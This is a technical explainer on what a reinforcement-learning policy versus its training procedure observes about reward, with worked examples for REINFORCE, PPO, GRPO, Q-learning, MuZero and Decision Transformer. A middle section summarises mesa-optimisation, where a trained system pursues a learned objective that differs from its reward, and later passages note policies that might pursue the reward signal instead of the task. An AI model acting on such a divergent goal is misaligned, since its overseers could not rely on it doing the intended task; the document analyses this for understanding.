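# What a trained policy can observe about its reward, and what its training procedure can observe

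## The policy and the training procedure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, a scoring rule turns the results into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train walking robots, programs that play board and video games, and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

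The *policy* is the function that training produces. It takes inputs and anything it holds in memory, and returns a probability for each available action. The *training procedure* is everything that runs the policy, scores what it does and changes it. The training procedure needs the reward to compute these changes, but the policy may or may not receive it. Engineers decide whether it does when they build the system, and descriptions of the system often don't say which they chose.

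### One training run

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) describes a very small problem, taken from a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues, that shows how all the parts work. It has two states and two actions. The states can be pictured as two adjoining rooms that look exactly alike, and the actions as a robot going left or right. From the left room, going right takes the robot through the door and earns a reward of +1, while going left runs it into the wall and earns −1. The right room is the mirror image.

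The *state* is the complete description of the environment at a given moment, here just which room the robot is in. The *observation* is the policy's input at a step. Since the rooms look alike, the observation is the same in both and carries no information about the state. An *action* is the policy's output, here left or right. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the policy's working memory is usually cleared. Here, each episode lasts four steps and starts in a room picked at random.

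The simplest policy with any memory is a table with three rows. One row applies at the first step, one when the last action was "left", and one when it was "right". Each row holds one number, the probability of going right next. These three numbers are the policy's *parameters*, the adjustable quantities that determine how it behaves (a large neural network has billions of them). All three start at 0.5.

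Suppose the first episode starts in the left room and the table produces right, right, left, left. The robot passes through the door, hits a wall, comes back through the door and hits the other wall. The training procedure records the four steps and computes the rewards, which are +1, −1, +1 and −1. It then changes the parameters with a crude rule. For each step, it adds 0.05 times the reward to the probability of the action taken, in the row that produced that action. In the first-step row, the probability of going right rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The "last action was right" row produced one bad move to the right and one good move to the left, so its probability of going right falls to 0.40. The "last action was left" row produced a bad move to the left, so its probability of going right rises to 0.55.

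The next episode uses the new numbers, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is the *outer loop*, the part of the training procedure that repeatedly updates policies (in other systems it selects or copies them). A visit to either of the two memory rows always pushes that row in the same direction, and ten visits are enough to take it from 0.5 to certainty. The first-step row drifts in no consistent direction, because the starting room is random and the input doesn't reveal it. The resulting policy alternates between right and left.

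That policy is close to the best possible. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (each later step counts nine tenths as much as the one before), a policy that receives the true state earns a total of 10 by Spaan's formulas, and alternation earns at least 8. Without memory, a policy that always picks the same action has an expected total of at most −8, and one that picks at random gets 0. The table never received a reward as input.

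| | Does the policy receive it? | Does the training procedure receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Room (the state) | No | Yes, to compute the reward |
| Observation | Yes | Yes |
| Last action | Yes, from memory | Yes, with the rest of the episode |
| Reward | No | Yes |
| Parameters | No; they make up the policy | Yes; it reads and rewrites them |

### Partially observable decision processes

The two rooms are an instance of a general model, the partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what happens next, with no need to look further back. In the standard formulation, that of Kaelbling and colleagues (1998), a POMDP has six components:

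- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- a transition function T, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R, which gives the reward for taking action a in state s
- a set of possible observations Ω
- an observation function O, which gives the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′

The reward function and the observation function are separate items on this list, and the definition does not connect them. An engineer may include the reward in the observation or leave it out, and either choice yields a valid POMDP. A complication is that the reward can depend on the state before the move, while the observation depends on the state after it. Kaelbling and colleagues address this in a footnote, explaining that letting observations depend on the earlier state adds no expressive power because a larger set of states can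 achieve the same thing.

Their own method leaves the reward out. The policy works from a *belief state*, a list that assigns a probability to every state the environment might be in. After each step the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The right-hand side contains the old belief b, the last action a and the new observation o. It contains no reward.

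This omission can hurt performance. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. The robot's belief starts at one third for each non-goal cell. After it moves east once and doesn't see the goal, its belief across the four cells is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. The robot is equally likely to be just west or just east of the goal, and the right next move is east in the first case and west in the second.

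Suppose the reward function also subtracts 1 whenever a step ends in the fourth cell. If the policy does not observe its reward, the tie remains. If it does, a reward of −1 shows that the robot is in the fourth cell, while a reward of 0 rules that cell out and raises the probability of the second to about 0.82. The two versions have the same states, transitions and rewards, but different best policies. Izadi and Precup (2005) made this point in general form in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They noted that the usual belief update ignores rewards, and reported that an update using them had advantages in speed and solution quality on several standard problems.

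Later works differ on whether the policy observes the reward. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) defines a policy as a map from the history of observations and actions to a distribution over actions. The reward is a function of state and action and is not part of that history. The textbook-style *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also builds its belief state from observations and actions alone. In *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn* (2019), however, the agent sees both the observation and the reward at every step.

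*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) comments most directly on the mismatch. In the standard model, actions depend on past observations and actions, but in the learning literature they sometimes depend on past rewards too. The paper argues that this literature has therefore always implicitly counted rewards among the observations, a point "not sufficiently highlighted". "Always" is probably too strong, because the policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), π(aₜ | oₜ), depends only on the current observation. That paper also says that the agent has access to the reward signal. Both statements are correct if "the agent" includes the learning procedure, which receives the reward, as well as the policy, which uses the observation to pick the action.

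### Three questions to ask of any system

Most of this confusion clears up once a description of a system answers three questions.

1. What does the policy receive when it chooses an action?
2. What does the training procedure receive when it scores and changes the policy?
3. Does "the agent" mean the policy, the training procedure, or both together?

The third can reverse the meaning of a technical claim. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the ordinary set-up assumes the agent always observes its rewards. Some recent work drops this assumption by studying "monitored" processes, in which a separate component, the monitor, passes on either a number or a blank. Which one it passes on may depend on whether the agent has pressed a button or entered an area with instruments in it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*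 (2025) gives a problem whose rewards are never observable as an example of a "hopeless" one.

If "the agent" includes the learner, an agent that never observes its reward can't learn, because the update rule has no reward to use. But "the agent" can also mean only the trained policy, and it is ordinary for a policy never to observe its reward. The table in the two-room problem never did, and it still ended up with a nearly optimal policy.

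The same goes for the statement that "the agent wants reward". In a thin sense, a system wants something if it changes its behaviour to collect more of it. After the two-room policy has learned to alternate, an engineer reverses the signs of the rewards, so hitting a wall now earns +1 and passing through the door earns −1. If the outer loop is still running, each step through the door lowers the probability of alternating. After twenty visits to each memory row, the policy has completely reversed, and the robot keeps hitting the same wall. The whole training system wants reward in the thin sense, because its behaviour changes to collect reward whenever the engineer changes what earns it.

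If the engineer freezes the parameters before reversing the signs, the robot keeps alternating and collects −1 at every step after the first for as long as it runs. Reward shaped the policy's behaviour during training, but the frozen policy does not respond to it. In this example, "the agent wants reward" is true of the training system but not of the policy it produced.

The example is designed to give the policy little information, so its conclusion does not apply to every policy. A policy that receives its reward as an input, or has learned facts about its scoring from elsewhere, might respond when the scoring changes. Whether it does has to be checked for each system.

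### Optimised for something, or optimising for it

The question entered the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, largely through *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes what a training process optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Its plainest example is a bottle cap, which designers have optimised to keep water in a bottle but which does not itself run a search or pursue a goal.

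They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine whether a system is an optimiser. Training optimised the two-room table for reward, but the table is not an optimiser by this definition because it only looks up a row.

Some learned systems might qualify as optimisers, for instance a neural network that has come to plan. The paper defines terms for this case. The *base optimiser* is the learning algorithm, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to select among possible systems, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward. A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained system that is itself an optimiser ("mesa" serves as an opposite to "meta"), and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to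 choose among its own outputs. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training happened to find.

The objective a policy learns can agree with its reward function throughout training and still differ from it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a policy trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards, so the training procedure cannot distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the policy may go to the doors, go to the red objects, or fail altogether. The reward function is the same in all three cases, but the behavior depends on what the policy learned, because its actions no longer depend directly on the reward function once training has ended.

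The stronger claim that a policy cannot pursue a reward it never observes needs a separate argument. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways information about the base objective can enter a trained system. It can come through parameter updates, as it did in the two rooms, or through the input channel, in which case the system may model the objective accurately while pursuing something else. They add in a footnote that even information from updates may have no direct bearing on what the system pursues, since it can be stored as background knowledge about tasks.

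The paper argues from theory, imagined mazes and an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who often choose to have no children. The frozen table shows that the distinction holds without experiments. Whether a given neural network contains a mesa-objective, and which one, is an empirical question.

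## Tracing where the reward goes in each kind of algorithm

An engineer can find out what the policy and the training procedure each receive by working through a short procedure:

1. List every component, including learned predictors, graders, stored data and any code that sits between the environment and the policy.
2. For each component, write down its inputs while the system is acting.
3. Write down its inputs again for the moment when the training procedure changes parameters.
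4. Mark every place where the reward appears.

It matters whether a mark falls on an input, which the component can use to compute its output, or only on an update, which changes its parameters. "The network learns from reward" is true in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes the general claim that the model never "sees" the reward. It describes the same cycle of acting, scoring and updating as in the two-room problem, with gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps) as the update rule. The essay compares this process to breeding the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving dogs biscuits. The claim is correct for the simplest algorithms, needs qualifying for several others, and is wrong for at least one.

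### REINFORCE, with one update by hand

REINFORCE is the simplest of the *policy-gradient* algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters directly. Its components are a policy, an environment that produces rewards, and an update rule. Many versions also keep a *baseline*, a number to compare each reward with, such as the average reward so far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the general form of the update:

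g = E[ ∇θ log πθ(a | s) · A ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The gradient ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. E is an average over recorded steps. A is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, and it is the only term that contains the reward.

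For example, a policy might choose between two actions, left and right. It stores a preference for each, both starting at 0. The softmax function converts preferences to probabilities by raising e to the power of each preference and dividing each result by their sum, so equal preferences give 0.5 each. The policy picks right, and the environment returns a reward of 1. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 gives an advantage of 0.5.

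For a softmax policy the update is short enough to do by hand. *0208 Gradient Bandit*, a programming notebook, writes it out as follows, with α for the learning rate, R for the reward, b for the baseline and π for the action's current probability:

- chosen action: new preference = old preference + α(R − b)(1 − π)
- every other action: new preference = old preference − α(R − b)π

With a learning rate of 0.1, the preference for right rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the preference for left falls by the same amount. The probability of going right becomes 1/(1 + e^−0.05), or about 0.5125. A reward of 0 would have lowered it to about 0.4875, and a reward of 0.5 would have left it unchanged.

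The policy never took the reward as an input. The next time it acts, it computes its probabilities from the numbers 0.025 and −0.025. A reward of 10 against a baseline of 9.5 would have produced the same numbers, so the policy could not recover the reward from them even if it could inspect its own parameters.

### PPO and its critic

Schulman and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which usually replaces the simple baseline with a critic. The critic is a second learned function, V(s), that predicts the total future reward from a state. The training procedure builds the advantage out of terms like this one:

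δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. If the critic predicts 0.5 and the episode ends at once with a reward of 1, then δ is 0.5, and the first update is the same as the one above.

PPO goes over the same recorded steps several times, so it limits how far they can move the policy. It divides an action's new probability by its probability at recording time. With a limit of 0.2, a step whose action has a positive advantage stops raising that action's probability once this ratio passes 1.2. In the two-action example, this happens at a probability of 0.6. On seven simulated robot tasks, this setting averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without a limit, the average was −0.39.

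The critic doesn't take the reward as an input either. It takes a state and outputs a prediction, which the training procedure compares with the rewards that followed. In some systems the critic also receives simulator state that the policy never does. Once training ends, engineers can delete the critic without changing how the policy acts.

The policy and the critic are harder to separate during training when they share layers. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks in their robot experiments, but *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the two often share parameters, especially when the input is an image. The shared layers process the image and pass the result to an action head and a value head. The training procedure minimises a combined loss, so the critic's errors change layers that the policy also uses.

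For example, the shared layer of a tiny network might be a single weight of 0.5, which multiplies an observation of 1 to produce 0.5. The value head outputs this number unchanged, so the critic predicts a reward of 0.5. The action head uses the same number as its preference for going right, against a fixed preference of 0 for left, which gives right a probability of 0.62. The episode then returns a reward of 1. The critic's squared error is (0.5 − 1)², and one gradient step on this error alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the shared weight to 0.6. This raises the probability of going right to 0.65, even though the update didn't use the policy's own part of the loss.

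If the action head had reversed the sign, the same step would have lowered the probability of going right from 0.38 to 0.35. So the critic's update changes behaviour, but not necessarily towards more reward. It makes the features better for predicting reward, and the effect on actions depends on how the action head uses those features.

When an actor and a critic share layers, the critic's gradients carry information about the reward into those layers during training. The actor still receives only observations when it chooses an action. After training, the shared layers may well hold a prediction of future reward that the action head can use, but they don't hold the reward that the environment has just issued.

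### GRPO for language models

When engineers train a language model this way, the state is the question plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources to train language models.

PPO requires a policy, a grader, a critic that is typically about as large as the policy, and a frozen copy of an earlier policy called the *reference model*. The grader in *DeepSeekMath* is a *reward model*, a network trained to score responses. The training procedure subtracts a penalty from this score when the policy drifts away from the reference model. The critic therefore learns to predict the score minus the penalty, and "the reward" can mean the score either before or after the subtraction.

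GRPO removes the critic and moves the penalty from the reward into the loss. It samples a group of responses to the same question, scores each one, and computes

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the four responses in a group get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Code that divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) In the basic version, every token in the correct response gets 1.73, including the tokens in any mistaken steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tries a version that scores each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on.

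Under this rule, the effect of a reward of 1 depends on the other rewards in the group. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each correct response gets an advantage of only 0.58. If all four are correct, they all get 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that a group with all successes or all failures contributes no gradient apart from the penalty term, and its training code keeps only the samples with nonzero advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that engineers often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than PPO because the advantages depend on comparing responses, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt.

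When the policy generates a token, its input is the question and its own earlier tokens. The input does not include its score or the other 63 responses, so the policy cannot observe how its response compares with them.

Tools complicate the trace because a model that searches the web or runs code gets the results back as text. *CriticSearch* (2025) trains a search agent with GRPO and masks the search results during the update, so that only the tokens the policy wrote contribute to the gradient. The policy still sees the results, which it needs to answer the question. If a coding tool returned the result of the test that determines the reward, the policy would be reading its reward as an input, even if the update masked that result.

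### Q-learning

Q-learning learns a function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It usually has no separate policy network. The policy is the rule "take the action with the highest prediction", with some random actions during training for exploration.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to learn seven video games from screen images. They write that the agent observes an image and in addition "receives a reward", equal to the change in the game score. The network, however, takes only the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and outputs one prediction per action. The reward goes into the target for those predictions:

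y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the current predictions are 2.0 for left and 1.5 for right. The program tries right at random, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state where the highest prediction is 2.0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for right moves a tenth of the way to the target, to 1.63, and the policy still chooses left. If the same thing happens four more times, the prediction reaches 2.03 and the policy switches to right.

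This deployed policy therefore consists of predictions about reward. An engineer can't delete them, as they could PPO's critic, because nothing would be left to choose the action. But since they are only predictions, a frozen network would make the same moves on the same screens after the scoring changed, just as the frozen two-room table would.

### MuZero: planning with a learned model

MuZero is a program that plays board games and Atari games by searching through imagined futures. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give it three learned functions:

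- The representation function converts recent observations into an internal state.
- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a candidate action, and produces the next internal state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function takes an internal state and produces move probabilities and a value, which is a prediction of the reward still to come.

Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari games. Each simulation follows a path of candidate actions and scores the path, for a path of length l, as

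G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡvₗ

Every r and v in this formula is a prediction. The search prefers actions with a high average G and adds a bonus for actions with high move probabilities but few visits so far.

MuZero's search scores paths using both predicted reward and predicted value, although descriptions sometimes say that it looks for high value rather than high reward. Suppose one path has predicted rewards of 1 and 0 and ends in a state with a predicted value of 2, while another has rewards of 0 and 0 and ends in a state with a value of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first scores 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62 and the second scores 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. The search therefore favours the first path, even though its final state has a lower value. In board games, where no points arrive before the end, the scores depend mostly on the value prediction.

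MuZero's training procedure saves the environment's actual reward in a store of past games, then uses it to compute the loss. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes the target of the reward prediction as "the real reward received". When MuZero chooses an action in an Atari game, its inputs are the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, with no separate entry for reward.

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had a simulator containing the rules of the game. When its search reached the end of an imagined game, the search used the simulator's result instead of the network's prediction, so AlphaZero's planner had access to the true scoring rule.

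MuZero's search makes it an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Its internal objective consists of learned predictions, so if the scoring changed, a frozen MuZero would keep searching for whatever used to earn reward. How much the search affects its play varies by game. In Go, longer searches helped a great deal. In Atari games, the gains were smaller and levelled off at about 100 simulations, and MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the move probabilities alone. A trace can establish that predicted reward enters the choice, but measuring how much difference it makes requires experiments like these.

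### Decision Transformer: asking for a return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) puts the reward in the network's input and leaves it out of the loss, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, and it is trained on recorded episodes. At each step it receives the state, a stretch of earlier states and actions, and a number called the *return-to-go*, and it learns to predict the recorded action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this "return-conditioned sequence modeling".

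During training, the return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the recorded episode. The training procedure can compute it because the episode is already over. When the network acts, the future total is unknown, so the user enters the return they want in the same input. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received from that number.

If the user asks for a return of 10 and the first action earns 3, the next return-to-go is 7. The network's input covers the last several steps (30 for most of the Atari games), so it includes both the 10 and the 7, and their difference is the actual reward. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) explains that the decreasing returns-to-go give the policy its distance from the target, as measured by the reward function. If the input covered only one step, the policy would receive the 7 but couldn't tell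 how much the last action had earned.

The Decision Transformer is the clearest exception to the claim that models never see reward, so a deployed one needs something to measure or estimate the reward while it runs.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same network without the return-to-go, which gives some idea of how much it helps. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the network scored 267.5 in Breakout with the return-to-go and 138.9 without it. The scores were 106.1 and 85.2 in Pong, 2.5 and 2.1 in Seaquest, and 15.4 and 17.3 in Qbert, where the network did slightly better without it. Each game had three runs, and the Breakout results varied widely, so a benefit looks likely in Breakout and Pong but doubtful in Seaquest and Qbert.

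A network that receives a target return doesn't necessarily produce actions that maximize reward. Chen and colleagues give 1 for success and 0 for failure as example targets that a user can request. If the training worked, a request for 0 should make the network produce actions like those in the recorded episodes that failed.

### Actual, predicted and requested reward

The table gives the result of each trace, assuming that nobody has added the reward to the observation.

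| Algorithm | What picks the action | Inputs when acting | Where the reward enters training | Reward information available when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Policy | Observation | In the advantage, after subtracting any baseline | None |
| PPO with a critic | Policy | Observation | In the advantage and in the critic's target | None directly; shared layers may hold a prediction |
| GRPO | Language model | Question, earlier tokens, any tool results | In the advantage, after comparison within the group | None, unless the text contains it |
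| Q-learning | Rule that takes the highest prediction | Observation | In the target for the predictions | Predicted return |
| MuZero | Search through a learned model | Observations and past actions | In the targets for predicted reward and value | Predicted reward and value |
| Decision Transformer | Sequence model | Returns-to-go, states, past actions | In the input; the loss compares only actions | Requested return, and actual reward by subtraction |

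The last column mixes quantities that are easy to confuse because they can all be the same number. An actual reward is a measurement ("the last move earned 3"), a prediction is an estimate ("this move should earn about 3"), and a requested return is an instruction ("collect 3 from here on").

These algorithms respond differently when the scoring changes while the parameters stay frozen. Suppose a move that used to earn 3 now earns 0. A policy that takes its last reward as an input, as some policies with memory do, receives a 0 at the next step and may respond to it. MuZero still predicts 3. A Decision Transformer given a target return of 10 now has 10 as its next return-to-go instead of 7, so its behaviour may change too. The change may not help, because the network learned which actions go with which returns from episodes under the old scoring.

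### Common tracing errors

In standard PPO, no part of the program uses the critic to pick an action. The system includes a function that predicts future reward, but that doesn't mean the finished policy compares actions by how much reward they would bring. In Q-learning and MuZero, value predictions do help pick the action, so whether a value function is part of the deployed policy depends on the code that selects actions. An engineer might also keep a critic after training to choose among several candidate outputs, which makes it part of the acting system.

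It is also a mistake to infer the policy's input from the published algorithm. Engineers often put a *wrapper* around an environment, a layer of code that changes what passes between the environment and the policy. A wrapper can append the last reward to the observation, and a description of PPO or Q-learning will not mention it. Printing the exact input that reaches the policy is more reliable than reading the algorithm's description.

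In the Atari experiments, the reward is the change in the game score, which many of the games show on the screen. A policy that gets several frames could in principle read its reward from the change in the digits. Mnih and colleagues cropped the frames to roughly the playing area because their graphics-card code needed square images, and this probably removed some of the score displays. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe colour frames at 96 × 96 pixels and mention no cropping, so MuZero's input may include the score, though perhaps too blurred to read.

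The score on the screen can also differ from the reward used in the update. During training, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. Hitting a target worth 10 points and hitting one worth 200 then change the score on the screen by different amounts but give the same reward in the update, so a trace should record both the score and the reward.

The Q-learning system of Mnih and colleagues keeps the last million frames along with their rewards, and MuZero keeps the last million board games. This data is part of the training procedure, and the policy can't look anything up in it, so it doesn't count as the policy's memory.

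The opposite mistake is to overlook memory that the policy does read. A programmer may forget to clear a network's internal state between episodes, or a language-model agent may keep notes in a file that it opens at the start of each task. If the agent wrote down a score that a test suite reported during one task, the policy begins the next task with information about its reward. Tracing either episode alone could miss this, but engineers can catch it by tracing two episodes in a row and listing everything that survives the reset between them.

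## Deciding whether the policy should receive its reward as an input

Engineers sometimes deliberately include the reward in the policy's input, for instance with a wrapper. The policy can then keep learning about its task after parameter updates stop, but it might also come to pursue the reward signal instead of the task.

### A bandit with and without the input

A *two-armed bandit* is a slot machine with two levers, or arms. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and a coin toss before each episode decides which is which. The policy remembers which arms it has pulled and observes nothing else.

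If the policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, training can't raise its average reward. Each arm is the good one in half of all episodes, so every pull earns 0.5 on average, whichever arm the policy chooses.

A policy that receives its last reward can stay with the same arm after a 1 and switch after a 0. The first pull still earns 0.5 on average. If that pull was on the good arm, the policy stays with probability 0.9 and earns an average of 0.9 on the second pull. With probability 0.1 it wrongly switches and earns an average of 0.1. The expected reward from the second pull is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and it is the same if the first pull was on the bad arm.

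With a longer memory, the policy can count all the evidence so far. A payout on the left arm and a failure on the right arm support "left is good" equally strongly, so the best policy pulls whichever arm has more evidence in its favor. Its third pull still earns 0.82, because two pieces of evidence can cancel out, but its fourth earns 0.88 and later pulls approach 0.9. Over ten pulls it collects about 8.4, compared with 5 without the input.

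Here the reward is evidence about a hidden state. After a payout on the left arm, the probability that left is the good arm is, by Bayes' rule, 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. Izadi and Precup's belief update also uses rewards as evidence, as did the robot in the corridor when it worked out its cell from a reward of −1.

Giving the policy its reward as an input helps only if the reward contains information the policy doesn't already have. In Go, every reward before the end of the game is 0, so showing the policy its reward would give it no information during play. A policy that already observes the full state also gains nothing, provided the reward function never changes.

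### Learning with the parameters frozen

The stay-or-switch rule is the same in every episode, so the training procedure can store it in the parameters. The policy has to hold in memory which arm is good, because that changes from episode to episode. *Recurrent meta-learning* splits information between parameters and memory in the same way, using a recurrent neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. Training on many related tasks teaches the network how to learn a new one.

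Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed this method at about the same time. In the version of Duan and colleagues, training runs as follows:

1. The training procedure draws a task at random, such as a bandit with a new arm order.
2. The network plays several episodes of it. At each step it receives the observation, its last action, its last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
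3. The network keeps its internal state from one episode to the next. The program clears that state only when a new task begins. Duan and colleagues call the whole series a *trial*.
4. The training procedure updates the parameters to raise the total reward over the trial.

A frozen policy of this kind can respond when the scoring changes, unlike the frozen two-room table. If an engineer swaps the two arms halfway through an episode, the stay-or-switch policy soon moves to the newly good arm. How well a policy responds depends on the rule that training found. The evidence-counting policy gets more reward on the ordinary bandit, where the arms never swap, but if it has built up a lead of eight observations for the left arm, it needs eight contrary ones to get back to even.

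Language models can do something similar without special training, because their context can hold past attempts and scores. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same task repeatedly, each time with all its previous responses and their numerical rewards in the prompt. Its responses improved as the context grew. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea and colleagues (2024) found that models could learn classification tasks from rewards in context, but learning was unstable and the models had trouble reasoning about their errors. The rewards in both studies describe past attempts, whereas the user of a Decision Transformer also enters the return they want it to achieve.

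### Policies that see only rewards and actions

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained policies that receive only past rewards and actions. They wanted policies that keep working when a robot gets a new camera or a game gets new graphics. These changes alter the image completely, but a drop in reward still means that the steering needs correcting.

In the simplest task, Pointmass, the policy must move a point to a target. Suppose the point moves along a line and the reward is minus its distance from the target. If the policy receives −3, moves the point one unit right and then receives −2, the point got closer, so the target must be two units further right. In a plane, a single reward only places the target somewhere on a circle, and the policy needs at least two exploratory moves to locate it. Each extra dimension requires more exploratory moves.

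Byrd and colleagues measured this disadvantage by adding dimensions while keeping the history length fixed. The table gives the reward each policy earned as a percentage of the maximum.

| Dimensions | Policy that receives rewards and actions | Policy that receives the state | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.73 | 99.83 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 97.11 | 99.60 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 95.94 | 99.48 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 88.12 | 99.34 | 11.22 |
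| 5 | 85.96 | 99.14 | 13.18 |
| 6 | 57.18 | 99.05 | 41.87 |

The gap grows from 1.1 points to 41.9, roughly doubling on average with each added dimension, though very unevenly. Byrd and colleagues expect exponential growth when the history is fixed. The numbers are consistent with that, but six points from one task are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The fixed history is probably part of the problem. Takens' embedding theorem, which concerns reconstructing a system's state from a series of single measurements, suggests that 2D + 1 measurements are enough for D dimensions, which means 3 for one dimension and 13 for six.

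Byrd and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss from seeing only rewards. If the policy can infer the state to within an error ε, and the value of the state under the best policy changes by at most L per unit of distance, they conclude that this loss is at most Lε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

The proof misses a source of loss, and the two-room problem is a counterexample. Both rooms are worth 10 to a policy that knows the state, so L is 0 and the formula gives a loss limit of 0. But a policy that starts without knowing its room gets the first move wrong half the time, which reduces its expected total to 9. The proof needs the stronger assumption that the value of each *action* also varies smoothly with the state, and the limit then becomes 2Lε/(1 − γ). The loss still grows at most in proportion to the error, so the main conclusion still holds.

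For the main experiments, Byrd and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network, to avoid choosing a history length in advance. They trained it with PPO on three tasks and compared it with policies that receive the state. The reward-only policies reached 95% of state-based performance in a two-dimensional Pointmass, 66% in Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 70% in Car Racing. The car sometimes left the centre of the track, apparently to learn from the change in reward, and then corrected its course.

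In a later comparison on Cartpole, the reward-only policy scored 836, which is 91% of the state-based policy's 915, so the earlier 66% is not a fixed ceiling for the task.

Changing the colours of the image made little difference to the scores, which went from 97.1 to 96.0 in Pointmass, from 759 to 755 in Cartpole and from 775 to 716 in Car Racing. The policy never receives the image, so these differences must be due to chance; the Car Racing scores had a standard deviation of more than 200. Without retraining, the racing policy also drove in a 3D version of the game and steered a simulated robot along routes through scans of two real buildings. Byrd and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

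### Dense rewards and an expert teacher

A reward-only policy needs a *dense* reward, one that varies informatively at nearly every step. If the reward arrived only at the goal, the policy would receive a string of zeros and have nothing to steer by. The original reward in Car Racing was too sparse, so Byrd and colleagues replaced it with

r = e^(−d) · cos θ

where d is the distance to the next waypoint and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the track. A car one unit from the waypoint and pointing straight along the track receives 0.37. If it points 60 degrees off, it receives 0.18. The number doesn't say whether the car has turned too far left or too far right, so the policy has to steer and see whether the reward rises.

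Computing this reward requires measuring the car's position and heading. In the building scans, the program computed the reward from the robot's position relative to recorded waypoints, and Byrd and colleagues assume that a real robot could get this position from a localisation system. The policy can do without a camera only because another component already tracks the robot's position. I therefore read the results more as showing how much task information one number can carry than as showing that a robot needs little information.

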